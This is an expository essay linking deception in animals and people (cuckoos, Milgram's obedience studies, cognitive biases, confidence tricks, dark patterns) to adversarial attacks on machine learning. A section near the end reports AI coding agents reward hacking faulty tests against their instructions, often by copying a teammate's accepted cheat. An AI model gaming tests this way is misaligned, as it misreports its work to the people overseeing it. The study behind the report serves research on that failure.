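Tian and colleagues tested whether the calls of cuckoo chicks make any bird feed its young more. They played recordings beside the nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos in their study area rarely use. An earlier survey there had found cuckoos in none of 349 swallow nests and in 62 of 373 nests of the local reed warbler. The swallows did not feed their chicks more. Males brought food less often during cuckoo calls than during silence or swallow calls, and so did females when the calls came from cuckoos raised by warblers. The cuckoo recordings were slightly quieter than the swallow ones, but that cannot explain why feeding fell below its level in silence. In machine learning terms, an attack developed on one target failed to transfer to another. Other such attacks do transfer. For example, the calls of shiny cowbird chicks made great tits feed their young more often, although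 cowbirds do not use great tits as hosts.

Some plants and predators also exploit animals' mating and feeding responses. Orchids of the genus *Ophrys* look and smell enough like a female insect that males try to mate with the flower and carry away its pollen. The flower hat jellyfish, *Olindias formosus*, has tentacles with fluorescent tips. Haddock and Dunn (2015), in *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, put one behind a clear barrier in a tank of young rockfish. Under blue light, which makes the tips glow, the fish struck at the barrier nearly seven times as often as when the tank held a dummy without tentacles or nothing. Under white or yellow light, which hides the glow, the jellyfish had no such effect.

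In a sensory trap, a courting animal imitates something that matters to the other sex for reasons unrelated to mating. Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, give the example of male lyrebirds, which mimic alarm calls so that females will not leave during courtship. Mizuno and Soma (2022), in *Star finches Neochmia ruficauda have a visual preference for white dot patterns*, describe male water mites that imitate the vibrations of prey. The female responds as she would to prey, which brings her close enough for the male to transfer sperm.

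### Why victims stay vulnerable

If deception harms its victims, we would expect them to evolve a defence. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, described the result as an arms race, in which each improvement on one side creates pressure for a counter-adaptation on the other. They also asked which side should be ahead, and argued that selection should act more strongly on rabbits than on foxes, because a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox only misses a dinner. They called this the life-dinner principle.

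The principle favours cuckoos over their hosts. A cuckoo chick that fails to fool its hosts dies, whereas hosts that are fooled lose one season's brood and may breed again. Cuckoos are also rare enough that many of a host's ancestors never met one, while every ancestor of a living cuckoo fooled its hosts. Dawkins named this the rare-enemy principle.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both principles into one model and found that the second easily overrides the first. In their model the death rate of a prey animal is

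μ + a · p · (number of predators / number of prey),

where μ is the death rate from all other causes, a is the number of attacks that each predator makes in a given time, and p is the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose that μ is 0.5 a year, a is 10 and p is 0.5. With ten prey animals to each predator, the death rate is 1.0, and a defence that lowers p to 0.4 reduces it to 0.9. The average life becomes 11% longer. With a thousand prey animals to each predator, the same defence reduces the death rate from 0.505 to 0.504, and life becomes only 0.2% longer. A defence with even a slight cost would not spread. The predator's need to catch something stays the same however many prey there are.

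Deception can also persist because defending against it would mean giving up something valuable. Suppose that 99 of every 100 bright specks a small fish sees are food and one is a lure, and that being caught is as bad for the fish as losing 50 meals. A fish that strikes at every speck gains 99 meals for an expected loss of 50, so it does better than a fish that ignores them all. Natural selection would favour a choosier fish only if it could tell lures from food without losing much in the process. The same reasoning applies to tricks that do the victim little harm, as when an insect wastes a few minutes at an orchid.

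### Victims that learn or evolve to resist

Some animals have evolved to tell a mimic from what it imitates. In several species of splitfin, a group of small freshwater fish, males have a yellow tail band that resembles a damselfly larva, and it first attracted females because they tried to eat it. Fissette and colleagues describe how responding to the band made females worse at catching real larvae, so females evolved to need a stronger stimulus to respond, and males evolved brighter bands. Females eventually stopped treating the band as food, but they still use it to judge males because a bright band takes substantial resources to produce.

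The sea lamprey shows how narrow such a defence can be. Migrating lampreys find spawning streams by the smell of larvae, and mature males attract females with one of the same chemicals. Larvae also release larger amounts of a second chemical, which females ready to spawn use to avoid larvae and approach only males. Fissette and colleagues gave migrating females that were not yet ready to spawn a choice between two mixtures of these chemicals, one in the proportions released by larvae and the other in those released by males. The 31 females that made a choice showed no clear preference, although females did prefer the complete smell of larvae to that of males. Females seem to use the second chemical as a defence only when they are searching for a mate, when a mistake would be harmful.

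Serious harm to the sender of a deceptive signal can also protect receivers. Steiger and Stökl (2014), in *The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals*, review evidence from a moth whose males prefer the stronger scent of large females. Small females that smelled rivals spent longer releasing scent on the first day, then died sooner and laid fewer eggs. Someone who alters a digital picture faces no comparable harm to discourage them.

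People may discount some tricks without learning to. In *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements* (2014), Bateson, Tovée and colleagues showed 60 students photographs of women of medium build, each standing between two heavier or two thinner women. The students judged a woman thinner when her neighbours were heavier, which is the usual size-contrast illusion. Their judgments of her attractiveness did not change, although small real differences in build affected those judgments strongly. A second experiment with 96 students gave the same pattern, with weaker statistical support. Bateson and colleagues infer that mate choice has evolved to be immune to this illusion. More simply, people may judge attractiveness from more of the body, since eye tracking showed them looking less at the waist and more at the chest when they did so. Either way, an error in one judgment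 did not carry over to another that depends on similar information.

Natural selection is a form of adversarial training, because victims that resist an attack leave more descendants. When Mądry and colleagues train neural networks this way, they search for the most harmful permitted change to each picture. Natural selection tests animals only against attacks their actual enemies have developed, and the common and damaging ones have the most influence. It therefore offers no general protection against a new kind of attack, though a new attack may still fail. *Evaluating Aversion to Eye‐Like Stimuli as a Foraging Deterrent* (2026) reports that 13 of 36 herring gulls pecked at a box with artificial eyes and 23 at a box with squares, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Coral reef fish did worse against a green laser pointer that Haddock and Dunn took underwater. By day, wrasses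 and goatfish chased the dot across the sea floor for many minutes, and some fish bit at it.

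## Obedience and gradual escalation, from the 1960s

A designed situation can influence what people do as well as what they perceive, and can even lead them to do things they believe are wrong. The best-known evidence comes from the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran between August 1961 and May 1962.

### Milgram's procedure

Volunteers came for what they thought was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The teacher watched the experimenter strap the learner to electrodes in the next room, then tested him on pairs of words and pressed a switch to shock him for each mistake. The thirty switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, and each mistake called for the next switch up. The shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four scripted prods, ranging from polite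 requests to continue to a statement that the teacher had no choice.

In the first version, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and later fell silent. All 40 participants went to at least 300 volts, and 26 of them (65%) went to 450. Psychiatrists who read a similar protocol predicted that roughly one person in 800 would go to 450 volts, about 500 times lower than the real rate.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the counts against his handwritten data sheets. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the learner was a stranger who cried out from the next room, and the experimenter stayed with the teacher and told him to go on.

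| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Learner did not cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner cried out from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
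| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In the 21 versions where obeying meant going up to 450 volts, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) obeyed. The famous 65% rate therefore describes one version, not a general human tendency. Haslam and colleagues used a regression to separate factors that overlapped between versions and found that explicit instructions to raise the voltage had the strongest effect. The prestige of the setting, which textbooks often stress, had no reliable effect, and 19 of 40 people obeyed in a shabby office away from Yale.

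### Doubts about the data

Many participants seem to have suspected that the shocks were not real, and Milgram's own notes suggest that some versions were hard to take seriously. Someone who thinks the learner is acting does nothing wrong by pressing the switch. Differences in results between versions might also reflect how believable each version was, and Haslam and colleagues could not correct for this because they had no measure of belief. Signs of stress do not show that participants believed the shocks were real, since people also become stressed in virtual-reality versions, where the victim is plainly artificial.

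Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's view of human nature, cites archival work suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high rates of compliance. These problems seriously weaken the experiments as an estimate of how people behave under an ordinary authority. They matter less to whether an adversary can steer people, because an adversary would also revise the script until it worked and improvise when someone resisted. Milgram's adjustments were a trial-and-error search on the real target, much like the one natural selection carries out for cuckoos.

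Later researchers have stopped the procedure early for ethical reasons. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, tested 70 adults and ended each session at 150 volts, where the learner first protests aloud. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Burger copied, 26 of 40 participants continued to the end. They were 79% of those who went past 150 volts, so about 33 must have passed that point. The share of Burger's participants who were willing to go past it was only slightly lower. Unlike Milgram, Burger found that people who had watched someone else refuse obeyed about as often as the rest, possibly because they saw one person refuse, while Milgram's participants saw two.

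Polish experiments suggest that obedience is still common. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that 90% of 80 participants pressed all ten switches in a shortened version of Milgram's experiment. According to Science in Poland, the rate was also 90% when a robot gave the instructions. These figures are not directly comparable with Burger's, because pressing the tenth switch is a weaker test of obedience than continuing after the protest that follows it.

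### Why people continue

Milgram attributed this obedience to deference to authority. He thought people can enter an "agentic state", in which they carry out someone else's wishes and do not feel fully responsible for the result. This fits the low obedience rates when the experimenter left or gave no instructions. But when Milgram later asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, the fully obedient ones assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. And the polite prods tended to work, while the fourth prod, the only outright order, always led to refusal.

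Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram on both points, arguing that people may blame themselves more afterwards than they did at the time, and that the order broke an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. Their own experiment weakly supported their prediction that people who had first taught the learner the material would feel responsible for his mistakes and so obey less. In that group, 31 of 40 reached 150 volts, compared with 36 of 40 among those who only tested him, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who had taught him needed significantly more prompts from the experimenter.

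Fear of an awkward confrontation may explain some apparent deference. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that grouped versions of Milgram's experiment by whether stopping required openly defying the experimenter. On average, 54.61% of people obeyed in the versions that required open defiance, compared with 11.25% in the others. On this view, participants face two unpleasant options, hurting the learner or confronting the experimenter, and distance from either person makes it easier to hurt or confront them. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a similar model by the same two psychologists.

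In the 1980s, Gilbert proposed that the small steps themselves lead people to continue. The first shock is very weak and each later one is only 15 volts stronger, so no switch marks the point where the shocks become unacceptable. A person who refuses to give 165 volts also has to explain why 150 was all right. Burger's 79% fits this account, but the figure would also be high if the people most inclined to refuse had already quit. Participants who chose the voltage themselves had the same thirty switches and only one of them reached the top, so small steps were not sufficient. Grzyb and Doliński, in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, noted that no experiment had yet demonstrated this effect of small steps in Milgram's design.

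Experiments with milder requests give better evidence on the effect of small first steps. For *Compliance without pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser telephoned some Californian housewives and asked them to answer a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked these women, and others they had not called before, to allow a two-hour visit by a team of men who would list everything in the house. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those called for the first time. Psychologists call starting with a small request the foot-in-the-door technique, and salespeople use it.

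The foot-in-the-door effect seems real but smaller than it first appeared. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined studies in which both requests were for help with a good cause. They found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, which would raise agreement from 22% to a little under 40%. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original procedure in two countries. The procedure worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

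The usual explanation is that people who agree to a small request come to see themselves as helpful and then act accordingly. Dolinski objects that people get several requests a day and turn some of them down, so it is unclear why one small favour should change how they see themselves. It is also doubtful that the explanation extends from favours to harm. In 132 comparisons involving 14,443 people, Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another, and people who had behaved badly were more likely than others to do a good act afterwards. These studies suggest that a first wrong act is not enough to make people commit another, but none of them had an authority insisting on the next step, so they do not rule out escalation in Milgram's laboratory.

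The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher give a different account, known as engaged followership, in which people continue because they identify with the experimenter's scientific purpose and think they are contributing to something worthwhile. That would explain why requests worked better than orders. Haslam and Reicher also asked people to read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and judge whom participants would identify with. Milgram's participants had obeyed more in the versions where these readers expected them to identify more with the experimenter.

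Grzyb and Dolinski reply that in one of the versions with the highest obedience, the expert readers expected participants to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test. No single account explains the whole pattern. In the regression by Nick Haslam and colleagues, factors on the experimenter's side and the learner's side had about equal weight, which counts against any theory that considers only one side.

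### Whether obedience resembles an adversarial example

Milgram's results meet the second standard set out at the start, that an adversary can steer people's mistakes. He chose the act in advance, and between 2.5% and 92.5% of participants performed it, depending on the arrangement. The participants' own values can also define what counts as a mistake. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* treats a felt conflict with those values as part of obedience. This separates obedience from the illusions and altered pictures discussed earlier. An observer who sees a dog in an altered picture of a cat doesn't know anything is wrong, but many of Milgram's participants protested and still carried on.

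A sequence that leads someone to do what they would refuse if asked directly can be compared to a perturbation that changes a network's output but not its weights. The comparison is weaker than it first appears because each participant went through only one version of the experiment. The evidence that the same person would have refused a direct request for 450 volts therefore consists mostly of predictions, and the psychiatrists' predictions about the experiment were badly wrong.

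The sequence also gives participants evidence about whether the shocks are harmful. Suppose the learner's cries leave a participant thinking it equally likely that the shocks are harmful or harmless. The participant also expects a scientist to stay calm 90% of the time if the shocks are harmless and 30% of the time if they are harmful. If the experimenter stays calm, Bayes' theorem puts the chance of harm at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. The participant may therefore continue with the same values because the shocks now seem less likely to be harmful. The pixel changes that make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon give no such evidence about the animal. In this respect, obedience is closer to the checker shadow illusion, where a designer exploits an inference that is usually sound.

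The manipulation is also substantial. It takes an actor, a machine and a long series of requests, and people resisted it in most of the versions where Milgram removed one of the conditions that encouraged obedience. The experiments therefore don't support the third claim, that a tiny change to almost any situation would be enough.

### Obedience and peer pressure in language models

Researchers have also tested language models using Milgram's design. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), a model predicted what a described participant would do at each step, and 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end. Because Milgram's original experiment had only 40 participants, this rate is statistically indistinguishable from his 65%. The model's training data probably included accounts of the experiment, and predicting a character's behaviour is different from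 obeying.

*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) gave models a personality before the test. GPT-4o withdrew at about level 6 on average when told to be highly agreeable, and at about level 34 when told to be highly disagreeable. DeepSeek V3 changed in the same direction but much less. The study concluded that the models did not behave like people with those personalities, so such simulations are poor evidence about human obedience.

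Tests of the models' own conduct are more informative. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task. In reward hacking, an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

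Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the difference must have come from the input. Milgram could not make that comparison because he could not run the same person through both versions of an experiment from an identical starting point.

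Besides creating social pressure, the record still let agents learn what the system would accept and see a method that worked. Vaid found evidence that both mattered. With no teammate's cheat in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Yet when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

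Dissent reduced cheating, as it reduced obedience in Milgram's experiment with two defiant teachers. When the record showed one cheater and had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 if one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 if there were two warnings. A warning was much less effective when the cheat had official approval. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

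Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Of these agents, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. This looks like one bad act leading to the next, a pattern Ferguson and colleagues did not find in people, but the agents may just have remembered what the system had accepted.

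The weakness varied widely by task and model. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a differently designed study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

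## Cognitive biases, confidence tricks and dark patterns, from the 1970s

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that a small change to a single question, much simpler than Milgram's elaborate staging, can shift people's answers in a predictable direction. Psychologists call such systematic errors cognitive biases. Tversky and Kahneman attributed them to heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but fail in particular ways.

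### Anchoring, framing and decoys

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment in 1974 in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, even though the wheel provided no information about the United Nations.

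Anchoring has replicated strongly. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). Their four anchoring questions produced differences of roughly 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. However, the anchors were true statements, such as that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, and a sensible person might take them as hints. Random anchors have replicated less well. When other researchers repeated a well-known experiment in which random digits shifted the prices people would pay, they found much smaller effects.

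Framing changes how options are described without changing the options themselves. In a 1981 example, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group saw the same certain option described as "400 people will die", and only 22% took it. The gamble saves 200 people on average in both versions.

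Klein and colleagues also found this effect, at about half its original size (0.60 standard deviations instead of 1.13). It is less clear what the effect shows. David Mandel reported in 2014 that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the effect disappeared in his experiments when the text said "exactly 200". Other researchers dispute that explanation.

A decoy is an extra option that hardly anyone wants but that makes a similar option look better. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely asked 100 students to choose between a web subscription to a magazine for $59 and a print and web subscription for $125, and 32 chose print and web. He offered another 100 students the same choice plus a decoy, print alone, also for $125. None of them chose the decoy, but 84 chose print and web.

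The decoy effect has the weakest record of the three. In 2014, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce it had worked reliably. The same year, Shane Frederick and colleagues found that it mostly disappeared when people could see or taste a product instead of reading numbers about it. A journal has also retracted a study that claimed a decoy improved hand washing. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) lists this retraction and several others in a review of "nudges", subtle changes meant to improve people's decisions. It also cites an analysis that put the average effect of nudges at only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. That average covers very different interventions, so some may still work well.

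Anchoring and framing let a designer choose the direction of the effect in advance, which random noise would not do. The error is easy to define for anchoring, because the true percentage of African countries in the United Nations is known. In the disease problem, neither choice is wrong on its own. The error is choosing differently when only the description changes. Because each group saw only one description, the experiment shows this inconsistency at the group level, not in any individual.

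### The defence of quick rules

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the 1990s that such experiments make people look worse than they are. A rule can fail on a problem designed to defeat it and still work well in the situations where people normally use it. He calls this fit between a rule and its surroundings ecological rationality.

One rule of thumb is that if you recognize only one of two things, you should guess that it is the larger. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the American students correctly chose San Diego. All the German students did, although many had never heard of San Antonio. The rule works because people hear more about large cities than small ones.

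A person using another rule, "take the best", checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and chooses using the first clue that favours either option. Gigerenzer's group tested the rule on 20 real data sets about subjects such as city sizes and house prices. It was right on 71% of cases not used for fitting, compared with 68% for multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together. Regression had been slightly more accurate on the cases used for fitting, so using more information had led it to fit chance patterns in that sample.

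Similarly, an image classifier can do well on natural photographs and fail on optimized ones. Recognition is a useful but non-robust clue, in the terms that Ilyas and colleagues use for image features. It correlates with size when nobody is interfering, but an advertiser can make a poor product familiar. Gigerenzer's results concern a rule's average accuracy over situations that nobody selected to defeat it. An adversary does select the situation, so the relevant measure becomes the rule's accuracy in the worst situation the adversary can create. A rule can have high average accuracy and very low worst-case accuracy, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

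The defence is stronger where the supposedly irrelevant feature carries information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found in 2003 that people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. A listener who draws conclusions from a speaker's choice of words is therefore often right to do so, and goes wrong mainly when the speaker chooses words to mislead. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* treats biases as predictable weak points that manipulators can exploit, while granting that the shortcuts behind them are useful.

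### How a confidence trick works

Swindlers exploited these shortcuts long before psychologists named them. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) analysed tricks that Wilson and two colleagues had researched and played on unsuspecting people for the British television programme *The Real Hustle*. They debriefed the victims afterwards and returned the money.

Their lottery scam shows the usual stages. First, a friendly woman starts talking to a wealthy man in a café, an approach that fits his expectations. A supposed acquaintance of hers then offers to sell a lottery ticket for £1,000, saying it is worth £2,800 but he cannot claim the prize because he is in the country illegally. As evidence, the woman phones the real lottery helpline, which confirms the numbers and reveals that the prize is over £100,000. The victim, who had been considering paying £500 for a £1,400 share,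 now expects more than £50,000. He pays his half and keeps the ticket, which the swindlers printed after the draw.

Stajano and Wilson think the offer is more tempting in two steps than it would be at £100,000 from the start, because the lower figure has already set the victim's expectations. This is an example of anchoring, though they did not test the one-step version. Outside television, swindlers may spread this build-up over days or weeks, then force a decision in minutes. A victim who meant to cheat the seller also has a reason not to go to the police afterwards, which protects the swindlers.

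From several hundred filmed tricks, Stajano and Wilson drew seven principles.

| Principle | What the swindler relies on |
|---|---|
| Distraction | People who concentrate on what they want overlook the rest |
| Social compliance | People seldom question someone who seems to have authority |
| Herd | A risk looks acceptable when others appear to be taking it |
| Dishonesty | Victims who have done something wrong avoid asking for help |
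| Deception | People are poor at checking the identity of strangers and objects |
| Need and greed | Strong desires make people easy to lead |
| Time | People in a hurry reason less |

In one trick, Wilson posed as a policeman and ordered a man to stay in his chair, and the man sat there for more than 20 minutes while the swindlers drove away. But Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that these were not controlled experiments, and the selection of cases favours tricks that worked. When one woman refused to give her details to a fake recruitment agency, the producer cut her from the episode. Psychologists at the University of Exeter provided better evidence by studying postal and email scams through interviews and an experiment. Stajano and Wilson report that several of the factors the psychologists found correspond to four of the seven principles: social compliance, herd, need and greed, and time.

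A swindler can also adjust to the victim. In Las Vegas, Wilson posed as a parking attendant, but one driver had been robbed that way before and refused to let him park the car. Wilson praised the car, suggested that the driver park it in front where he could watch it, and then asked him to leave the keys. The driver handed them over, so the precaution that blocked the attack he knew about made a different one easier.

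### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan automated this kind of adjustment in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). Their experiments resemble an attack on a machine more closely than any others on human judgment, because a computer found the manipulation by searching for what worked on a model of the victim.

They began with records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They fitted a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict each person's next choice. Its inputs were the person's last choice, the reward it brought and what was on the screen. Training minimized

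L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ),

where Θ stands for the network's weights and πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability that the network gave to the choice a that person n actually made on trial t. The loss is low when the network gives high probabilities to people's real choices. These models were tiny, with Dezfouli and colleagues listing between 3 and 10 recurrent units for each task.

They then froze the model and trained a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or received, and it earned a reward when the simulated person behaved as the experimenters had specified. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on real people.

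Finally, they used the trained adversary on new participants recruited online. In two of the tasks, the model tracked each participant's choices and passed a running summary to the adversary, which used it to respond to that person. In the terms used for image attacks, the adversary had full access to the model, but its attack on people relied on transfer from the model.

| Task | People whose choices trained the model | New participants | Result |
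|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target square on average, against 50% for no preference |
| Press a key for one shape but not for another | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with the shapes in random order |
| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 with a profit-seeking adversary, 155 with a fair one | Each adversary did better at its own goal than a partner who repaid at random |

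The task with two squares came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to find the best way of biasing choices. Participants chose a square on each of 100 trials and learned whether it had earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply put more rewards on the target. In simulations, it first rewarded the target repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on that square, it placed rewards on the other one, where they would go unnoticed. If the person chose the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often.

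Dezfouli and colleagues also found evidence that the attack depended on human habits. They trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. This adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the model of people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary designed for people got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. An attacker therefore needs a model that resembles the victim, as with transfer attacks on image networks.

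In the key-pressing task, participants saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common shape (90% of them) but not for the rare one. Here the adversary fixed the order in advance, without access to anyone's responses. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people tend to make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people would not be on guard. Participants made 2.2 more errors over the 350 trials as a result.

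The investment task shows longer-term planning. In each of ten rounds the participant received 20 units and sent some amount x to a partner, the adversary. The experimenter tripled it, and the adversary returned a share p. The participant therefore ended the round with 20 − x + 3px and the adversary with 3x(1 − p). Setting these equal gives the share that makes a round fair:

p = 2/3 − 10/(3x).

For an investment of 10 units, the fair repayment is one-third, which leaves each side with 20. For investments below 5 units, it would have to be negative, so the round cannot be made fair. The profit-seeking adversary started with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The experimenters had not programmed this sequence, and its generous start resembles the early wins in a confidence trick. The fair adversary also repaid generously at first, but it used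 the higher investments that followed to even out the totals.

These results meet the standard of steering people towards a chosen outcome, with some reservations. In the task with squares, Dezfouli and colleagues compared the result with an even split rather than with a group that received the same rewards in random order. It is also unclear how far the participants were making a mistake, since they had been rewarded more often for choosing the target square. The adversary also controlled everything that happened over 100 trials, which is far more control than slightly changing a picture.

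Shani-Narkiss and colleagues produced a similar bias without a neural network, using a rule they had designed by intuition and entered in Dan and Loewenstein's competition. The rule gave people a pattern to follow by rewarding every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and it broke off the pattern whenever they tried the other side. Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved with different participants. They earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28.0 and the rest 24.6, a difference of 3.4 cents at one cent per reward.

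In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the competition's organizers instead concluded that schedules built from mathematical models of choice worked best. The two papers may be comparing different entries. The rule by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues responded to each choice and beat the best schedule fixed in advance by about five percentage points.

### Dark patterns

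Commercial websites can run a similar search on their customers by showing different designs to different visitors and keeping the one that earns the most. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks that make people buy or sign up for things they did not intend to. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) defines them as design choices that benefit a service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make if they were fully informed and able to choose alternatives.

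"Dark Patterns at Scale" (2019) describes a study of about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 popular shopping sites. The researchers collected text from the pages with an automated browser, grouped it and checked the groups by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about 11%, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. The true number must be higher because the program read only text and missed tricks that rely on colour or layout. On 183 sites the patterns were deceptive. A typical example is a "limited-time" discount that restarts when the visitor reloads the page. The researchers also identified 22 companies that supply ready-made dark patterns to websites.

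A survey of this kind cannot show whether the designs work. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested their effect by randomly assigning American adults to different versions of an offer for identity-theft protection, which participants believed would cost them money. With a neutral design, 11.3% accepted. Mild dark patterns raised this to 25.8%, and aggressive ones, which made refusing laborious, raised it to 41.9%. The aggressive version also annoyed people, while the mild one did not. In a second experiment, hidden information and trick questions worked well, but messages urging people to act now did not, which is some evidence that Stajano and Wilson's time principle does not apply in every setting.

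A later experiment, described in University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, tested whether people can resist when they know what they want. Strahilevitz and three colleagues built a realistic imitation of a video streaming site and asked more than 1,700 people to sign up. Half were told to choose the most private setting every time. Repeated requests to reconsider, less visible information, unfavourable defaults and extra clicks led people to give up more privacy, including many who had been told to protect it. This result is particularly useful because participants who accepted data sharing despite those instructions made a mistake by the standard of the task, whatever their own preferences.

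Regulators have begun to impose large penalties. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. In July 2025, an appeals court had struck down the commission's rule requiring companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, because the commission had made a procedural error in adopting it. In March 2025, California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website required two steps to refuse advertising cookies and one to accept them. Amended Californian rules on such choices took effect in January 2026. Strahilevitz, who helped write California's earlier rules, is studying their effect with colleagues. The University of Chicago Law School says they have found that the rules work but that companies exploit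 gaps and invent designs the regulators had not foreseen.

### AI agents on the same websites

AI agents that browse and shop for people now encounter dark patterns too. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that agents fell for a dark pattern 41% of the time when a site contained only one. When a site contained several, the agents completed fewer of their tasks on average, and some patterns that had failed alone worked in combination.

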